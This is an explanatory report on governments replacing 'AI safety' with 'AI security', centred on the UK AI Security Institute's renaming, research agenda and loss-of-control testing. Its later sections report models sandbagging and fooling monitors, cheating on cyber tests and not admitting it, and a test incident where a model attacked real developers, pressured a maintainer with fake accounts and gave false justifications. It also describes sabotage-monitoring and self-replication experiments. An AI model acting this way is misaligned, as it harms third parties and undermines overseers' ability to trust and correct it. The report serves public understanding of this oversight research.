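# The change from "AI safety" to "AI security" in government and company vocabulary

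## What "AI safety" and "AI security" meant before 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests the most capable AI models, the AI Security Institute. Four months later the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes dated from the same week of November 2023, when officials used "AI safety" for fears as different as chatbots helping terrorists, software discriminating, false news spreading widely, and machines escaping human control. People in the field had never agreed on what the term covered, which makes it hard to say what a new name might leave out.

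### Accidents and adversaries

Engineers in older industries use "safety" to mean preventing unintended harm and "security" to mean stopping people who intend harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of aviation, where safety rules set standards for aircraft and for flying them, while security covers passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors and police on board. Diplomats also negotiated nuclear safety (accidents) separately from nuclear security (theft and sabotage).

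Safety engineers and security engineers also use different tools and estimate risk differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains the difference in tools with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to check for errors. But an attacker, Eve, can rewrite the message and compute a matching checksum, so guarding against her requires a code that depends on a secret key. A fault that occurs by chance once in a million runs is tolerable in many systems, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time, as Qi and colleagues point out. Safety engineers can therefore often work with averages over likely conditions, while security engineers have to plan for the worst an attacker can do.

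A second distinction defines safety as protecting the outside world from the system, and security as protecting the system from outsiders. Like the first, it classes a burst boiler as a safety problem and a stolen blueprint as a security problem. The two distinctions can conflict when someone uses a properly working machine to hurt another person, as in much of what governments fear from AI. The presence of an adversary suggests a security problem under the first distinction, but the harm to the outside world suggests a safety problem under the second.

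### How "AI safety" grew

Early AI safety research had little to do with attackers. According to Lin and colleagues, the field formed from the mid-2000s around the goal of keeping artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level or greater ability across most tasks, controllable and beneficial. In 2016, the much-cited paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shifted attention to accidents in existing machine learning, such as harmful side effects, and treated security as a neighbouring field. Some later writers included security problems in safety, others wanted safety to cover the social setting of AI systems, and at least one security practitioner treated safety as part of security. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed scientific review, counted preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety.

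Translation added to the confusion because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have one word for both safety and security. If a negotiator proposes a deal on "AI safety", the other side may think it is about security.

Qi and colleagues worried that loose wording would leave gaps in policy. If academics call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include security without saying so, officials who know the narrower meaning may write rules that omit it. The researchers cite medical devices as an example. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk framework for device safety, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance telling manufacturers to consider cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress made that a legal duty. The example is only suggestive, because devices were also going online in those years, which may explain the gap as much as vocabulary does. Officials who hear only "security"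 could likewise leave out accidents.

### One chatbot, three definitions

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, gives working definitions of both terms. "AI safety" means preventing harms that are "deliberate or accidental", whether physical, psychological, social or economic. "AI security" is much narrower and means protecting AI systems from malicious attacks that disrupt, damage or steal them or leak their information. Whether dangerous chemical advice counts as a safety or a security problem depends on the definition, as the following comparison with the two academic papers shows.

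| What happens | By intent (Lin and colleagues) | By what needs protecting (Qi and colleagues) | UK government, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaner asks which products are safe to mix, and the chatbot wrongly suggests a pair that gives off toxic gas | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A poisoner asks how to make the gas, and the chatbot answers | Unclear | Safety | Safety |
| The chatbot refuses, and the poisoner tricks it into answering | Security | Both | Safety, and arguably security |

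The poisoner's plain question is hard to classify. The poisoner intends harm, so by the test of intent it should be a security matter. But Lin and colleagues formally define AI security as resilience against attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and a plain question attacks none of them. When they sort the concerns about chatbots, they put avoiding harmful instructions under safety and preventing intentional misuse under security, and this case involves both. Their paper sets out to define the boundary between safety and security but doesn't quite do so for misuse.

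Jailbreaking means tricking a chatbot into bypassing its guardrails. Qi and colleagues count this as a security failure even when the chatbot's answer is useless, because the guardrail is a property of the system and an attacker has defeated it. They are responding to critics of jailbreak research, who often argue that a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be of practical use and question whether they pose a hazard. If the instructions work, there is a safety failure as well.

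None of these definitions matches the one governments adopted in 2025, in which "AI security" means countering crime and threats to national security that involve AI. That meaning covers a serious poisoner, with or without a jailbreak, but not the cleaner.

### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its makers' or users' intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. A chatbot that misleads a user also does something its makers did not want, but this is not loss of control if they can retrain it or switch it off. A 2023 UK government paper described the danger as human overseers no longer being able to constrain a system's behaviour, and listed abilities worth testing for: deceiving operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene. Qi and colleagues give an example in which nobody is malicious. A learning agent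 learns to prevent its operators from shutting it down, because a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task.

Misuse occurs when a system does what a user wants and the user intends harm. A developer can limit misuse by refusing requests, vetting customers and guarding the model against theft. Those measures do little about a system whose own aims have gone wrong. That risk calls for alignment (making the system's aims match what people intend) and oversight that the system cannot evade. Skill at hacking or deception matters for both risks, so an institute that tested for it out of concern about criminals could also learn something about how hard the system would be to control.

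Misuse fits tolerably well under either word, but loss of control fits better under "safety". Qi and colleagues place uncontrolled "rogue AIs" there, and Lin and colleagues do the same with misaligned objectives and threats to human existence. The adversaries that Lin and colleagues list are all human (hackers, criminal organisations, state-backed groups and insiders), though one could bring loss of control under security by treating the AI system itself as the adversary. In the engineers' vocabulary, then, replacing "safety" with "security" removes the category that covers loss of control.

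### The Bletchley summit and the two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit*, named misuse and loss of control as the event's two areas of focus and acknowledged wider societal risks without focusing on them. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which distinguished "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control" in frontier AI. The declaration covered fairness, privacy and "bias mitigation" in an earlier paragraph on the risks of AI in daily life, and called those issues critically important too.

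The British institute's remit was wider than the summit's focus. Sunak launched it on the summit's second day, turning an existing government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent body. According to the press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "humanity losing control of AI completely", which the government rated as extreme but the least likely.

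The founding paper turned this into four areas for evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do:

- capabilities that help malicious people, for instance in cybercrime, chemistry, biology or disinformation campaigns
- societal impacts, including psychological harm, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of a system's safeguards and cybersecurity
- loss of control

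The institute's work included security from the start. The UK government wrote, "Both AI safety and security are in scope", and argued that only governments could run tests involving national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. The institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and had no say over releases.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute's tasks were to evaluate and mitigate "dangerous capabilities" and to write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as watermarking AI-generated content, privacy and "harmful algorithmic discrimination". The US Department of Commerce's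 *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) added standards for the "safety, security, and testing" of models. The White House did not name misuse or loss of control in the institute's remit, though both could fit under "dangerous capabilities".

Harris gave the clearest official statement of the broad meaning of safety in her speech that day, which the White House published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She said that defining AI safety meant addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk". She described a pensioner who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm and a father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and asked whether these harms were not existential for the people concerned. Her examples of threats to humanity as a whole were cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons,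 both forms of misuse. The United States had endorsed the Bletchley wording on control, but its new institute began with a much weaker public commitment to addressing the risk of losing control of AI than the British one. This difference matters when comparing what each institute lost in 2025.

Even specialists disagreed about how broadly to define AI safety. Qi and colleagues mention a panel convened by the National AI Advisory Committee, a US federal advisory body, at which some participants objected to expanded definitions and others replied that the institute could not do its work without them.

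### How "safety" became a political word

President Joe Biden had signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI two days before Harris spoke. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* opens with a warning that irresponsible use could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. Harris said the order would also require AI developers to submit safety test results to the government. The order combined model testing with civil rights policy, which gave critics of either a reason to reject all of it.

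President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The US institute remained because the Commerce Department had set it up within NIST, but it lost the mandate it was meant to support.

Three weeks later, political leaders and technology executives met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. The hosts, President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India, emphasised innovation, investment and access, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February. In the recording broadcast by Shivaram (2025) on NPR, he began by saying he would talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he dismissed as the title of an earlier summit. His most widely repeated line, which introduces The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and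 the EU*, was that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance thought heavy regulation would stifle a young industry, and he suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to keep competitors out. His other complaint was about speech. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* quotes him attacking European law for "policing so called misinformation", and Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the removal of ideological bias from AI among his four priorities. Vance used "bias" to mean political slant built into algorithms, whereas Harris had used it to mean discrimination by them.

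Neither complaint is about loss of control. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance as saying that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He also warned that hostile foreign powers were using AI for surveillance, censorship and military ends. Threats from enemies were still a respectable subject for American officials, but the word "safety" now suggested regulation and content policing, and this association hurt the standing of the other concerns the word had covered. American business had its own reasons to welcome the change. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's turn away from safety a "much-needed paradigm shift".

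More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Britain also declined, but denied that it was following Washington. Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary announced a new name for the AI Safety Institute (Jackson, 2025, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*).

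## The UK renames its AI Safety Institute, February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. His department issued a press release the same day. On 24 February Kyle sent a letter to a parliamentary committee and made a written statement to Parliament. All four texts emphasise national security and crime, and all but the press release also mention loss of control.

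### The press release

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ties the new name to the economy. Officials argued that a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its adoption. They said the institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the development of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

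All four are examples of misuse. Kyle described the threat the same way, promising protection from people who would "use AI against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". The words "control" and "autonomous" do not appear in the press release. Officials referred to "the most serious risks posed by the technology", which could include loss of control, but only a reader who already knew the institute's work would have thought of that.

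The UK government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In 2023, it had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects the institute would test. Freedom of speech had not been one of the four areas for evaluations, and the closest subject was disinformation. It is odd to rule out something the institute had not planned to study. The line may have been meant for Washington, since Vance had accused Europeans of policing speech three days earlier, but Kyle did not say so.

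Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in the same sentence promised a "renewed focus". Officials called the announcement a "reset" and wrote that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of British AI policy from that day. Ten days later, in the written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote instead that national security "will continue to be a driving principle". He added that the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

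In the press release, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, similarly said that its focus "from the start has been on security". The claim has some basis, since the founding paper put security in scope and planned tests for capabilities that help malicious people. But it holds only if "security" has its broader 2025 meaning, and even then it leaves out the paper's plans on societal impacts and loss of control.

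The "won't change" claim was literally wrong, because the same announcement added a team and dropped a subject, but it is more plausible as a claim about most of the institute's testing. In the trade press, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* instead called the new name a "significant shift" in mission and said the institute would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats. That is narrower than even the press release, which also covered weapons and child abuse.

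### Loss of control in the speech, the letter and the statement

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control", and he put this alongside their work on weapons and cyber-attacks. Towards the end, he cited the *International AI Safety Report* for the possibility of risks from AI models themselves as well as from malicious people. He said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence, "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided "at all costs".

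So the government had not abandoned the subject of loss of control on the day it dropped the word "safety". Kyle gave no reason for leaving it out of the press release. Lack of space is a weak explanation, since the release also covered a separate agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services.

The letter of 24 February is milder than the speech. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and repeated the warning about risks "from the models themselves". He said that nobody yet knew their full extent and that the country could not safely ignore them as AI spread into critical infrastructure. But he left the warning to the last substantial paragraph, presented it as a risk of "tomorrow", and dropped the words "control" and "catastrophic". The committee published the letter on 12 March, according to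 UK Parliament's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). By then, Kyle had already made nearly the same passage public in the written statement to Parliament, where he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

In all three texts Kyle treats a misbehaving AI model as a future security risk, which stretches the word "security" well beyond its use in engineering. The new name could therefore cover loss of control if ministers wanted it to. But readers have to be told that "security" includes loss of control, whereas they think of terrorists and fraudsters without prompting.

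Ministers continued to tell the public about risks from autonomous AI, with varying clarity. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a government answer in the House of Lords in October 2025, included "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's remit. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) later named "AI loss of control risk", a phrase missing from the 2025 press release, as a danger to essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

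In the speech, Kyle also gave the institute a new instruction that was not in the press release, which was to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether openly released or not. He had just praised US companies for taking security risks seriously, which suggests that he was thinking mainly of models from elsewhere. The government would share the results with allies but not discuss them in public. Testing foreign models for allies is closer to intelligence work than to the public science that the word "safety" had suggested, although the 2023 institute had also expected to handle sensitive material.

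### The criminal misuse team and the defence partners

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing. The first topic named for the team was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle said in Munich that reports of such material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year.

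The AI Security Institute was still advertising in July for someone to lead its criminal misuse work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The institute's accompanying post, *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, described three AI abilities that worried staff: generating realistic audio, images and video, planning elaborate schemes, and acting as agents that could keep a crime running without supervision. Staff planned to model how criminals might use these abilities, test AI models for them and look for possible countermeasures.

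The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes one test of whether models will help with crimes. Working with other parts of government, researchers wrote questions asking for technical help, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded and repeated the questions to make a large set and put them to a variety of models. Another language model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers would suggest that developers had not trained a model well enough to refuse. The researchers acknowledged that the test used only text and single questions, and that it measured whether models would answer. It therefore could not show how much a real embezzler would gain compared with searching the internet. They planned to study that separately with human participants.

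Ministers had stressed child sexual abuse material more than any other example, but the agenda mentions it only as an "emerging area" that the institute was exploring. The government responded partly through legislation, and its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes powers for ministers to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models for this kind of misuse.

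The institute's other partners were mostly defence and intelligence bodies. They included the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The press release also listed the Laboratory for AI Security Research and "the national security community".

These partnerships worried Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf took the defence laboratory's involvement as a sign that the government was turning to the military use of frontier AI. Khlaaf argued that such systems have security weaknesses of their own and that adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial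 scrutiny" "under the banner of security" might give the systems official approval before they were ready. Khlaaf proposed independent "safety critical evaluation", insulated from partnerships with industry.

This is an argument for keeping safety in the engineer's sense, even inside a security institute, because a military system has to work reliably as well as resist attack. But it goes further than the government's texts, in which the defence laboratory helps to assess the risks of frontier AI and its "dual-use" scientific abilities (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). The texts contain no plan to use the models for military purposes. The worry about independence has a firmer basis. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with leading AI companies, and the institute needed their cooperation to test models before release.

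### The critics and the government's answer on bias

Most British criticism was about bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias after the government had promised to address it. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Ministers had justified the new name partly as a way to build public confidence. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Birtwistle linking the change to Britain's refusal that week to sign the Paris declaration.

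Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that if the government stopped examining the data used to train AI, it would leave those decisions to the largest internet platforms. Neither Dudfield nor Birtwistle mentioned loss of control in the remarks that The Independent published, and Khlaaf did not raise it either. Loss of control is the omission that matters most for the institute's original purpose, but it drew much less comment than the topic officials had explicitly excluded.

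The institute also faced the opposite criticism, that it still worried too much about risk. In the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti treated "safety" and "security" as much the same mistaken emphasis. She said that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI, instead of "doubling down" on a narrow set of risks.

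Birtwistle had said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for bias. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias and freedom of speech through initiatives such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and do what their suppliers claim. Neither programme was obviously suited to dealing with freedom of speech, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge was about to end.

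The department launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, in 2023. It provided just over £465,000 for four projects and concluded in March 2025, the month after Kyle's letter, according to the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). Coefficient Systems, a software company, asked nine language models to rank nearly identical CVs under different names and found racial and gender bias that varied with the job. One model tended to prefer women for a human resources post and men for a senior software engineering post. Researchers at King's College London found that a model hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest performed worse for patients with short medical records. All four teams found some bias in the systems they studied, which was awkward for a government that had just removed bias from the remit of its main AI testing body.

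The department continued to cite the competition after it was over. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a July answer to a parliamentary question about gender bias, the minister Clark (2025) said the department had "recently concluded" the competition as part of its assurance work. The two programmes in Kyle's letter therefore partly overlapped. In November, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cited the competition again but also gave the stronger reply that equality law, data protection law and sector regulators already covered AI. Those rules can help people whom an AI system has treated unfairly, but they do not replace a team of specialists who test the most advanced models for bias before release.

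AI assurance lasted longer. In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap for independent companies that check AI systems, and promised a consortium to develop the profession, a skills framework and an innovation fund. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) puts the fund at £11 million, more than twenty times the budget of the fairness competition. But the fund focuses on "highly capable AI systems" and is meant to run alongside the AI Security Institute's work on advanced AI. The OECD's description does not mention bias, although the fund's rules might still allow projects on it.

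In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Responsibility for misinformation and online safety went to the culture department. The assurance consortium was launching that week, and Penketh wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS, the professional body leading it, was still waiting to hear which part of government would take on the consortium. By September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the consortium was working on a voluntary code of ethics and the innovation fund was only just opening for applications.

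## What the UK institute did about loss of control after its renaming

The institute published more about loss of control after its renaming than it had as a "safety" institute. Kyle had promised in February 2025 that its work "won't change". In December its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had moved to "a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name" (Beaumont, 2025). Neither description fits the institute's work on loss of control well.

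In March 2025, within weeks of the renaming, the institute (AISI under both names) advertised posts in its control and alignment teams "to counter loss of control", along with others in a team that deals with misuse. Staff warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the means of making them safe, and named developers losing control of highly intelligent systems as one of the risks.

### The research agenda

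In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published a research agenda with eleven areas. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, had listed four areas for testing. The table groups both lists by kind of risk.

| Concern | Areas for testing, October 2024 | Research areas, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse (chemical, biological and cyber); safeguards | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse; safeguard analysis |
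| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems; control; alignment |
| Social effects | Societal impacts | Societal resilience; human influence |
| Methods used across areas | None listed | Science of evaluations; capabilities post-training (getting a model's best performance in tests) |

The comparison overstates the growth, because the 2024 list covers only tests while the agenda also covers research on remedies, and because the institute had already announced theoretical work on loss of control in August 2024. But everything on the older list remained, and loss of control went from one area to three.

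Work on criminal misuse was also less new than ministers had suggested. By October 2024, AISI noted in a post, its societal impacts team was already considering how AI might enable crime. The same post gives manipulation and unsafe advice as examples of societal impacts but does not mention bias, which the institute's founding paper had included. Bias may therefore have become a lower priority for the institute before Kyle publicly removed it. The agenda still includes other social effects, such as overreliance on AI, labour market disruption, persuasion and emotional attachment to chatbots, and it describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025.

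The autonomous systems team, one of three areas working on loss of control, studies whether models could get around the restrictions on them and whether they tend to try. It uses methods from nuclear power and aviation to map the ways control could fail, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Researchers then break each dangerous ability into smaller skills and build a test for each skill.

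The control team assumes that a model may be misaligned and tries to stop it from doing damage even if it is. In its experiments, a model gets a legitimate job, such as writing code, and a hidden sabotage task. Researchers check whether the monitoring catches the sabotage. The AI Security Institute planned to focus on four kinds of sabotage: stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), stealing other secrets, running unauthorised copies inside an AI company, and undermining safety research. The team also wanted to learn from traditional security, which deals with human threats. The institute therefore brought loss of control under "security" by treating the AI system as the adversary, while its autonomy researchers kept using safety engineers' methods for preventing accidents.

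Alignment researchers try to build systems that would not attempt sabotage. The institute's alignment team began with honesty because it reasoned that a dishonest system could hide its other faults. One method it studies is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can identify the truth. The team looks for mathematical proofs that a system will be honest once this kind of training is complete. A known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need an impractically long time to refute it. Experiments are then needed to test whether the proofs' assumptions hold in real training. In its account of the agenda, the team wrote, "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI".

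### Money, staff and the Alignment Project

AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In May 2024, it had just over 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The technical staff seems to have roughly tripled, though the two categories may not match exactly. AISI does not break down the £66 million by research area, so the budget doesn't show how much it spends on loss of control.

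AISI's Alignment Project funds outside researchers to work on misaligned AI. By February 2026, according to AISI, it had chosen 60 projects and raised £27 million. The first round probably did not use all the money, since AISI told applicants in *Our priority research areas* to expect another round in summer 2026, so the average per project was probably less than £450,000. The government's entire competition on AI fairness had cost only slightly more than £450,000.

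Some of the £27 million is private money. AISI's list of the project's original backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. AISI therefore shares a funding programme with a company whose models it tests, which adds to the dependence on industry that Khlaaf had criticised.

The institute framed the project's two questions as matters of national security, in keeping with its new name. Applicants had to address how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security" (control), or how to design systems that would not attempt them (alignment). The UK government said more directly in a factsheet that the project funded research on risks such as "potential loss of control".

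There is better evidence that the institute opened teams than that it closed them. Besides its work on criminal misuse and societal resilience, it was publishing under the heading "Model Transparency" by May 2026 and had a "Control Red Team" by July (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). It stopped using the heading "Safety Cases", and the last post filed there is from 10 February 2025, four days before the renaming. But the institute continued to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The agenda describes them as work done across its teams, so this looks more like a reorganisation than an abandoned subject.

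### Autonomy and self-replication in the Trends Report

In December 2025 the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overview of its test results. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems and has a chapter called "Loss of control risks". In that chapter, staff wrote that many experts took the possibility of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control seriously, and described it as uncertain but severe enough to deserve close attention.

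The report tracks general autonomy by the length of software tasks that models can finish alone. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time.

The self-replication results come from RepliBench, a set of tests that the institute released in spring 2025. A model that could copy itself to computers its developers did not control would be hard to shut down. Researchers divided the process into stages instead of letting a model attempt it on the open internet. The stages were obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping that copy running. The researchers wrote tasks for each stage, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider, and simulated the outside services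 where they could.

The Trends Report uses 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. Models did best at the early stages of self-replication, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running.

A model that scores 60% on RepliBench has much less than a 60% chance of escaping. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time, and less often if its chances varied between stages but had the same average. Real defenders would lower the odds further. AISI designed the benchmark mainly to support the conclusion that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself. Higher scores are therefore less reassuring, but even success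 on every task would not prove that a model can replicate itself.

It also measures ability, not inclination. At the time of the Trends Report, AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves or spontaneously sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test to hide an ability. Models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. Methods for detecting sandbagging became less accurate when the researchers moved from small models to a larger one with a more complex task, so the lack of detected cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

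### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated without being asked to (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. Cheating on a test harms nobody directly, but the same month the institute found that a model had targeted real people.

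The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the test, a capture-the-flag challenge in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

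In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Staff then searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

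The institute published an incident report on 4 August and a longer analysis in October. The technical paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the evaluation as a simulation and replayed it to find out whether the model had misunderstood the limits of its task or disregarded them.

It is hard to attribute all of Mythos 5's attacks to an honest mistake about whether its targets were real. The model was in a test, and in the replays it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which partly supports the idea that it may not have intended real harm. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications for that belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

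Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from other developers, though the behaviour was especially prominent in Mythos 5. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The researchers recommended that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's output describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise that claim could excuse almost anything a model did in a test. They also warned that false justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept them.

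In the October analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) called the event a "serious incident" and attributed it partly to "failures of model alignment". AISI's definition of alignment includes respecting the limits a model has been given. The technical paper's title calls the event a "Security Incident". Both labels are reasonable, because a criminal might attempt such an attack, but no criminal was involved and the testers had not asked for it. A definition of AI security that covered only malicious people would have excluded this incident.

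The incident showed a model acting against its testers' intentions in the outside world, which is half of the definition of loss of control. It was not loss of control in the full sense, because people could still switch the model off. It was also a failure by the institute, which had given a capable hacking model open internet access with its safeguards off. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in these tests and has begun adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls.

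### The hardest simulated network

Cyber testing remained central to the institute's security work, and models' cyber abilities improved very quickly. In the Trends Report's tests, models attempted the first three of nine stages of an attack on a simulated network. They increasingly completed the easiest stage but rarely the other two. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company.

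Staff then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

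GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the attacker, because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not mean that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-defended company. It is still a large advance in eight months, and the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

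This is the kind of work one would expect from an "AI Security Institute", but hacking skill also matters for loss of control. In its 2025 agenda, AISI had already planned joint work between its cyber and autonomy teams on whether models could steal weights from an AI company. It filed the Zero Energy result under "Cyber & Autonomous Systems", a heading that combines two areas that were separate in the agenda.

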